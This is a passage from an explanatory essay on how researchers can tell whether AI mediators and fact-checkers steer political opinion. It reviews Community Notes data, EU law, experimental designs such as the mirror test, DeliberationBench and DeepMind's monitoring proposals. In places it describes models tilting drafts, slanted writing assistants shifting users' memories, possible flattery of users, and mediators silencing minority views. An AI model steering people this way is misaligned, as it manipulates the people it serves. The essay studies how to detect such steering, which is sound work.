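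Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, come closer to testing for a lean. Over three months, their own system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Using X's estimate of each rater's politics, they analyzed 108,169 ratings, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. Their regression implies these average ratings:

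| Raters | Human-written notes | Model-written notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that the model's notes received more positive ratings than human notes across the political spectrum. But the advantage almost disappears among right-leaning raters, and the gap between left- and right-leaning raters is about four times as large for the model's notes (0.111) as for human ones (0.028).

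This could mean that the notes leaned left, but there are other explanations. The model cited Reuters, the BBC and CNN more often than people did, and right-leaning raters may trust those outlets less. X also labels model-written notes, and the two groups may feel differently about AI. Raters marked the model's notes as argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), which counts against an obvious slant in the wording. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove the labels and ask people from both sides to rate notes on equally misleading left-wing and right-wing posts.

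X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, are closer to mediation. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes and found that Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Leaving out value judgments makes sense for fact-checking, but in a group statement it would remove much of what people wanted to say.

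Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other model-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. De and colleagues suggest that a shortage of raters is a major reason. They also found that notes improved less after suggestions from people with extreme politics. But their measure of extremity gives the far left and the far right the same score, so it can't show whether suggestions from one side improved the notes more. Researchers could use the public data to check this, and to check whether Grok adopts one side's suggestions more often.

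### Does EU law require a test for lean?

EU law doesn't clearly require such checks, according to the legal analysis by Tsirtsis and colleagues. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for a tendency to push opinions in one direction. Systems intended to influence votes count as high-risk and face stricter rules, including bias testing, but mediators and post explainers usually don't have that stated purpose. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would count a slant added to users' posts as such a risk unless further research showed that it harmed civic discourse or elections.

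The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to begin enforcing them in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Digital Services Act already applies, and in 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for breaches that included restricting researchers' access to public data. Outside auditors need that data to study posts and notes on the live platform.

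## How to tell genuine convergence from steering

Suppose two groups of neighbors discuss closing their high street to cars. In both groups, the average rating rises from 4 to 5 out of 7 and members' ratings end closer together. In one group, a parent's story about a near miss outside the school changed several minds. In the other, the mediator wrote a statement with two paragraphs in favor of closure and one sentence against it. The ratings are identical, so they can't show which group converged by itself and which one the mediator steered.

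A mediator can also steer a group without increasing agreement among its members. In the charity experiment, facilitators barely changed how closely groups agreed, but groups with a facilitator gave a smaller share to one charity.

Some convergence happens without any influence. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so if researchers select groups because their members disagreed, part of the disagreement will disappear when the members rate the same question again.

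### Comparing groups with different mediators

To measure steering, researchers need to know where a group would have ended up without the mediator. They can estimate this by randomly assigning groups to different conditions, called *arms*. The table gives invented results for an experiment in which many groups discuss closing the high street and members rate their support from 0 to 100.

| Arm | Average change in support for closure |
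|---|---|
| Members rate the question twice, with no contact | +1 |
| Members read one another's opinions | +4 |
| Human mediator | +5 |
| Model A | +10 |
| Model B | +6 |
| Model A, instructed to favor closure | +15 |
| Model A, instructed to oppose closure | +3 |

The groups that read one another's opinions without a mediator moved 4 points, so the participants' own arguments can't explain all of the 10-point shift with Model A. The other 6 points come from adding Model A to the process. This comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the model's lean, the effect of reading any joint statement, or the extra time people spent on the question.

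Without an unmediated arm in an experiment, researchers can easily mistake the effect of discussion for the effect of the mediator. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Group discussion consistently moved their decisions toward benchmarks of fairness. If a language model had facilitated every group, this shift could have looked like the model's influence.

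Comparing the model with human mediators helps to test whether any joint statement would have had the same effect. In the table, groups with a human mediator moved 5 points, so mediation in general doesn't explain all of Model A's 10. But human mediators are not a neutral baseline. If they happened to oppose closing streets, the comparison would exaggerate the model's lean.

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the organizers randomly assigned leaders to groups (*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, 2006). Differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved toward the leaders' own preferences, according to Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013). Humphreys and his colleagues recorded those preferences a week after the discussions,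 so the groups may have influenced the leaders too, though Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely. An experiment with human mediators should therefore use many mediators and record their views beforehand.

Human and machine mediators may also work in different settings, so a difference in outcomes could come from the mediator or the setting. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues designed a comparison that can separate the two, with 671 participants across automated moderation online, human moderation online and human moderation face to face. The two online arms differ in the moderator, and the two human-moderated arms differ in the setting.

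Random assignment to different models gives a cleaner comparison. Models A and B write for similar groups under the same procedure, so neither the participants' arguments nor the general effect of mediation can explain the 4-point gap between them. However, the gap doesn't show which model leans, and it can't reveal a lean they share. The second limitation is serious because most models lean the same way on political questionnaires.

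In the last two rows, researchers give a mediator known, opposite slants. Half the difference between the rows is 6 points, which is how far a deliberate slant moves a group. Half their sum is 9 points, which is the shift that occurs whichever side the model takes. This design can rule out that groups ignore a mediator's slant, but it doesn't show that an ordinary mediator has one.

Without any slanting instruction, Model A moved groups 10 points, 1 point above the midpoint of 9 between the results of the two slanting instructions. If those instructions are equally strong, the model's default lean has about a sixth of the effect of a deliberate slant. The same calculation for the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* gives about an eighth. A difference that small could be due to chance.

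Researchers haven't yet tested language-model mediators with opposite political slants, but Spada and Vreeland did something similar with human moderators. They had 107 students in a politics course at Yale discuss the course's requirements in 24 groups. The students could choose either three short papers or one short paper and a longer final one. Some moderators read three scripted statements supporting one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Others read neutral statements. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and their votes decided the requirements for the whole class.

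When moderators were neutral, 83% voted for the three short papers. Moderators who supported that option raised its share by 14 points, and those who supported the final paper raised its share by 20.5 points. The moderators had felt "paralyzed" by the script, so even limited interventions can apparently have a large effect.

The 14-point shift is less certain than its size suggests, since it was only marginally significant. Spada and Vreeland also analyzed the students' votes without adjusting for which students were in the same group. They argue that random assignment to groups made the adjustment unnecessary, but each script applied to a whole group, and group members influenced one another.

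### Reversing every opinion

The mirror test checks a mediator's drafts for a lean without using a second mediator. Researchers run the mediator on a group's opinions, then reverse every opinion and run it again. For example, a participant who wanted a street closed now wants it kept open just as strongly.

A mediator with no lean should produce a reversed draft. If the original draft scores 0.54, the mirrored one should score 0.46. Write $g$ for the part of the tilt that comes from the group and $b$ for the mediator's lean. Reversing the opinions changes the sign of $g$ but leaves $b$ alone, so the scores of the original draft $D$ and the mirrored draft $M$ are

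$$D = 0.5 + g + b \qquad\qquad M = 0.5 - g + b$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$b = \frac{D + M}{2} - 0.5 \qquad\qquad g = \frac{D - M}{2}$$

Suppose the original draft scores 0.58 and the mirrored draft 0.50. The mediator's lean is $(0.58 + 0.50)/2 - 0.5 = 0.04$, and the group's contribution is $(0.58 - 0.50)/2 = 0.04$. So half of the original draft's tilt toward closure came from the mediator.

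The calculation's most important assumption is that the arguments on both sides are equally strong. Suppose supporters of the high street closure can point to road accidents, and opponents have no argument as convincing. The supporters will have the better argument in both versions. A mediator that gives more space to strong arguments will tilt both drafts toward closure, and the formula will show a lean even if the mediator has no preference about closure.

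Researchers can reduce this problem by having outside readers rate the arguments and using only sets in which the two sides score about equally. But if a mediator's job is to report what a group thinks, researchers might still count the tilt as a fault, because badly argued opinions are part of what the group thinks.

The test has other assumptions:

- The reversed opinions match the originals in length, tone and detail. If a language model writes them, its own lean may affect them, so it would be safer to use human writers or to find real people with the opposite views.
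- The lean is equally large in both versions. A mediator that responds more strongly to angry opponents than to angry supporters would break this assumption.
- The position score treats both sides alike. If the classifier scores neutral text at 0.52, it adds 0.02 to the apparent lean.

Even when these assumptions hold, the test can't distinguish a political lean from a tendency to favor whatever the question proposes. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the test with a question that proposes keeping the street open. If the measured lean toward closure is 0.04 under the first question and zero under the second, the political lean and the tendency to favor the proposal each account for 0.02 of the first result.

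The mirror test also misses faults that affect both sides equally. If the five opinions average 0.57, a draft that followed the average would have a group part of 0.07. A group part of 0.04 would mean the mediator had pulled the group toward the middle, and it would do the same to the mirrored group. A mediator that dropped every minority opinion could also pass. Because the test involves only texts, it can't show whether a tilted draft would change anyone's mind.

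*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a related comparison for ordinary assistants. A language-model judge compares how an assistant treats two paired political topics, scores the asymmetry from 0 to 2 and labels its direction as left, right or none. The judge's instructions cover techniques such as omitting background that readers need to understand an event. A similar judge could compare original and mirrored drafts and catch slanted framing that a position score misses, although it might share the mediator's lean.

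### How many groups a test needs

Experiments with people need large samples to detect a modest shift. Members of a group influence one another, so the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Suppose group outcomes vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 points, and researchers want to detect a shift $\delta$ of 5 points, about the size of the apparent loss for the women's fund in the charity experiment. The number of groups needed in each arm is

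$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 400}{25} \approx 250$$

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. With five people in each group, two arms would need about 2,500 participants. Detecting a shift of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

By the same formula, a study with eight groups per arm could reliably detect only shifts of about 28 points or more. Spada and Vreeland had 24 groups, or eight per arm if divided evenly among three arms, so a study of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

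A null result from a study with 250 groups per arm can also be inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a 3-point shift. Similarly, the agree-bias test in the Habermas Machine experiments found no clear relationship but couldn't rule one out.

Researchers would need fewer participants if they adjusted for each group's starting position. If groups' average opinions before and after the discussion correlate at 0.7, the starting position explains about half of the variation in the outcome, and 130 groups per arm would be enough. Researchers could also have each group discuss several questions with different mediators, though earlier discussions might then influence later ones.

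The mirror test is much easier to run because it needs no participants once the opinions have been collected. If the scores of repeated drafts have a standard deviation of 0.05, comparing one original draft with one mirrored draft gives an estimate of the lean with a standard error of 0.035, almost as large as the lean of 0.04 in the example. Fifty drafts of each kind would reduce the standard error to 0.005. Researchers would still need opinions from many groups on many topics to learn how the mediator behaves in general.

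### DeliberationBench

Another approach compares a model's influence with that of a process many people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls for this comparison, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organizers survey them again.

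The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The topics included voting rules, energy, taxes and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model for an average of 10 minutes. The rest talked to it about travel.

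The shifts after these conversations had a significant positive correlation with the shifts in the polls, both for the questions about US politics (P = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (P = 0.01). The shifts after the travel conversations had no significant correlation with the polls (P = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. But only about 1,000 people talked about travel, so noise could more easily have hidden a correlation in that group.

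The models did not differ significantly in their overall effect on opinions. Their effects differed on one of the 12 topics (P = 0.01), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These results are evidence against a large lean that only one model has. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. A lean shared by all six models would not show up in this comparison.

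On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the conversations with the models, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The increase was significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (P = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

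Each participant talked to a model alone, so the experiment doesn't show how a mediator affects a group. Researchers could use the same method for mediated groups by comparing their shifts with those in a poll on the same proposals.

### Are Deliberative Polls a fair standard?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept a fair procedure without agreeing in advance which way opinions should move. In a Deliberative Poll, participants hear from opponents, learn about the issue and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. If a model moves people in the same directions as the poll does, that is at least some reason to consider its influence acceptable. Without a standard like this, critics could dismiss any shift they dislike as manipulation.

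But the polls may also have leanings. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) examined 65 other statements on which opinion had changed significantly in earlier polls in countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders rated the values each statement expressed. Whether a statement was liberal or conservative did not predict which way opinion moved (a correlation of 0.02). Participants tended to move slightly toward statements that looked beyond national borders (0.21), and perhaps toward egalitarian ones (0.17).

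Gastil and colleagues also report a weak shift toward collectivist statements, but their correlation and P value don't match. A correlation of 0.11 among 65 statements would normally have a P value of about 0.19, not 0.09. The clearest shifts occurred on 25 statements of fact, where the correlations were 0.43 for a global outlook and 0.53 for collectivism. These shifts might reflect what participants learned, or what the organizers chose to teach them. The data excluded statements on which opinion didn't move, so they can't show how common such shifts are.

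Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that no choice is free of bias. They also note that the method comes from Western liberal traditions and that polls become outdated. They left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. Poll moderators may also have an influence, although Deliberative Polls, unlike Spada and Vreeland's experiment, aim to keep them neutral.

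A more basic difficulty is that two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. A deliberative poll might raise support for solar power because participants questioned an engineer, while a model might do so by describing it in warmer language. The model could also share a lean with the people who wrote the poll's briefing materials. Researchers disagree even about what causes opinions to change within a poll. Smets and Isernia's *The role of deliberation in attitude change* uses data from EuroPolis, a European deliberative poll, to test three competing accounts of attitude change: heuristic, systematic and deliberative.

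A correlation can also miss a constant amount of support that the model adds to every proposal. Suppose a poll changes support for three proposals by −4, 0 and +4 points, and conversations with a model change it by +1, +5 and +9. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but the model's are always 5 points higher. Researchers should therefore compare the size of the shifts as well as their pattern, and check separately whether the model adds more support to left-wing or right-wing proposals.

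Deliberative Polls therefore seem better suited to flagging suspicious shifts than to clearing a model of steering. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences case by case. They worry especially about differences that benefit the company that made the model, which could arise in practice because half of their topics concern chatbots.

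### When a model supplies true information

Suppose the neighbors don't know that a similar town closed its high street and had a third fewer injuries. The mediator tells them, and support for closure rises by 6 points. This is steering by definition, but most people would rather know this fact when they decide, so steering can be legitimate.

Hewitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own benchmark. A model might give people accurate information that moves them in the opposite direction from a poll, and it would be wrong to penalize the model for that.

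Checking that a mediator's statements are true is not enough to rule out steering, though. Spada and Vreeland say that none of their moderators' arguments were misleading and that the scripts only prompted students to think about different considerations. Yet the two scripts moved votes in opposite directions, so at least one must have moved students away from where the full set of considerations would have led them. The moderators also endorsed an option, so the arguments may not have caused the whole shift. But a mediator could produce the same problem by choosing true facts from one side.

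Researchers could measure the effect of such selection by giving other groups a balanced briefing that also includes the best facts against closure, such as a fall in sales at local shops. If support in those groups also rises by 6 points, the information can account for the shift. If it rises by only 2 points, the other 4 probably came from what the mediator left out or how it presented the facts. People would still have to agree on what counts as balanced.

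Legitimacy may also depend on whether people know what influenced them. Hellquist (2023), in *On Deliberators' Awareness of Attitude Transformation*, argues that deliberative theory directly implies that this awareness matters, and that learning can change attitudes consciously or subconsciously. In DeliberationBench, about 44% of people who discussed a topic said the model had changed their views, so people do notice some of its influence.

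Tessler and colleagues found that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. This suggests that overt pressure was rare, but people can report only the pressure they notice. The slanted writing assistants even shifted people's memories of what they had thought before.

Opinion change is also more likely to be legitimate when it follows the participants' own reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people voiced in a discussion strongly predicted later shifts in group opinion. The relationship was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, but not when their arguments were more novel. In a mediated group, shifts that follow the members' best-justified statements suggest genuine convergence, while shifts that follow arguments only the mediator made suggest steering. The distinction is less clear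 when the mediator chooses which of the members' statements the others see.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI system could act as an "expert on tap", drawing on balanced material that people had checked in advance. They warn that improving a discussion this way could become "cooking the books" if the system silenced minority views or led people to a predetermined conclusion. One safeguard would be to have the mediator report only what the group thinks and to put the facts and their sources in a separate note, so members could see which claims came from outside the group.

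### DeepMind's proposals for checking a mediator

In their 2026 follow-up to the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building fairness into each part of a mediator and then monitoring the results. They want the set of drafts to reflect the range and proportions of opinion in the group, but individual drafts may favor one side. The embedding analysis from the original experiments could check this before anyone votes.

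The personalized reward model should be equally accurate for everyone. When its predictions of someone's preferences are uncertain, that person could answer a follow-up question. The voting procedure could also use a range of possible rankings for each participant instead of a single predicted one. These measures would help people whose opinions are hard for the model to predict. They wouldn't correct predictions that are confident and wrong, which is why Tessler and colleagues also suggest letting participants inspect and correct them.

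Checking becomes harder as groups grow, because nobody can easily compare one statement with 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest training a language model to criticize the statement, or having models debate its faults. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI assistance helped people find more flaws in summaries. But a critic with the same lean as the mediator might miss the same omissions, so using critics built on different base models would be sensible.

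They also propose dividing a large group into smaller ones. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the mediator would write a statement for each table. It would combine these statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the text at every level, and those at a table could compare its statement with just ten opinions.

The extra levels also give the mediator more chances to introduce a lean. If it adds 0.04 toward one side each time it writes, and each level passes on the previous tilt in full, the final statement will be off by 0.12 after three levels. Minority views face a similar risk. If one resident in ten holds a view, a typical table will have a single supporter. A mediator that drops lone opinions would remove the view at the first level, although 100 residents hold it. Checks would need to compare tables, since one missing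 opinion at a single table might seem unimportant.

Tessler and colleagues recommend tracking measures such as the influence of majority and minority opinions as developers change the system and organizations start using it. The mirror test would suit this monitoring because an organizer could rerun it on the same opinions after every change to the model or its instructions. If a lean appeared, the organizer could remove one instruction at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok, to check whether an instruction had caused it. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such systems. Whoever does, outsiders would need access to the drafts and instructions to repeat the tests.
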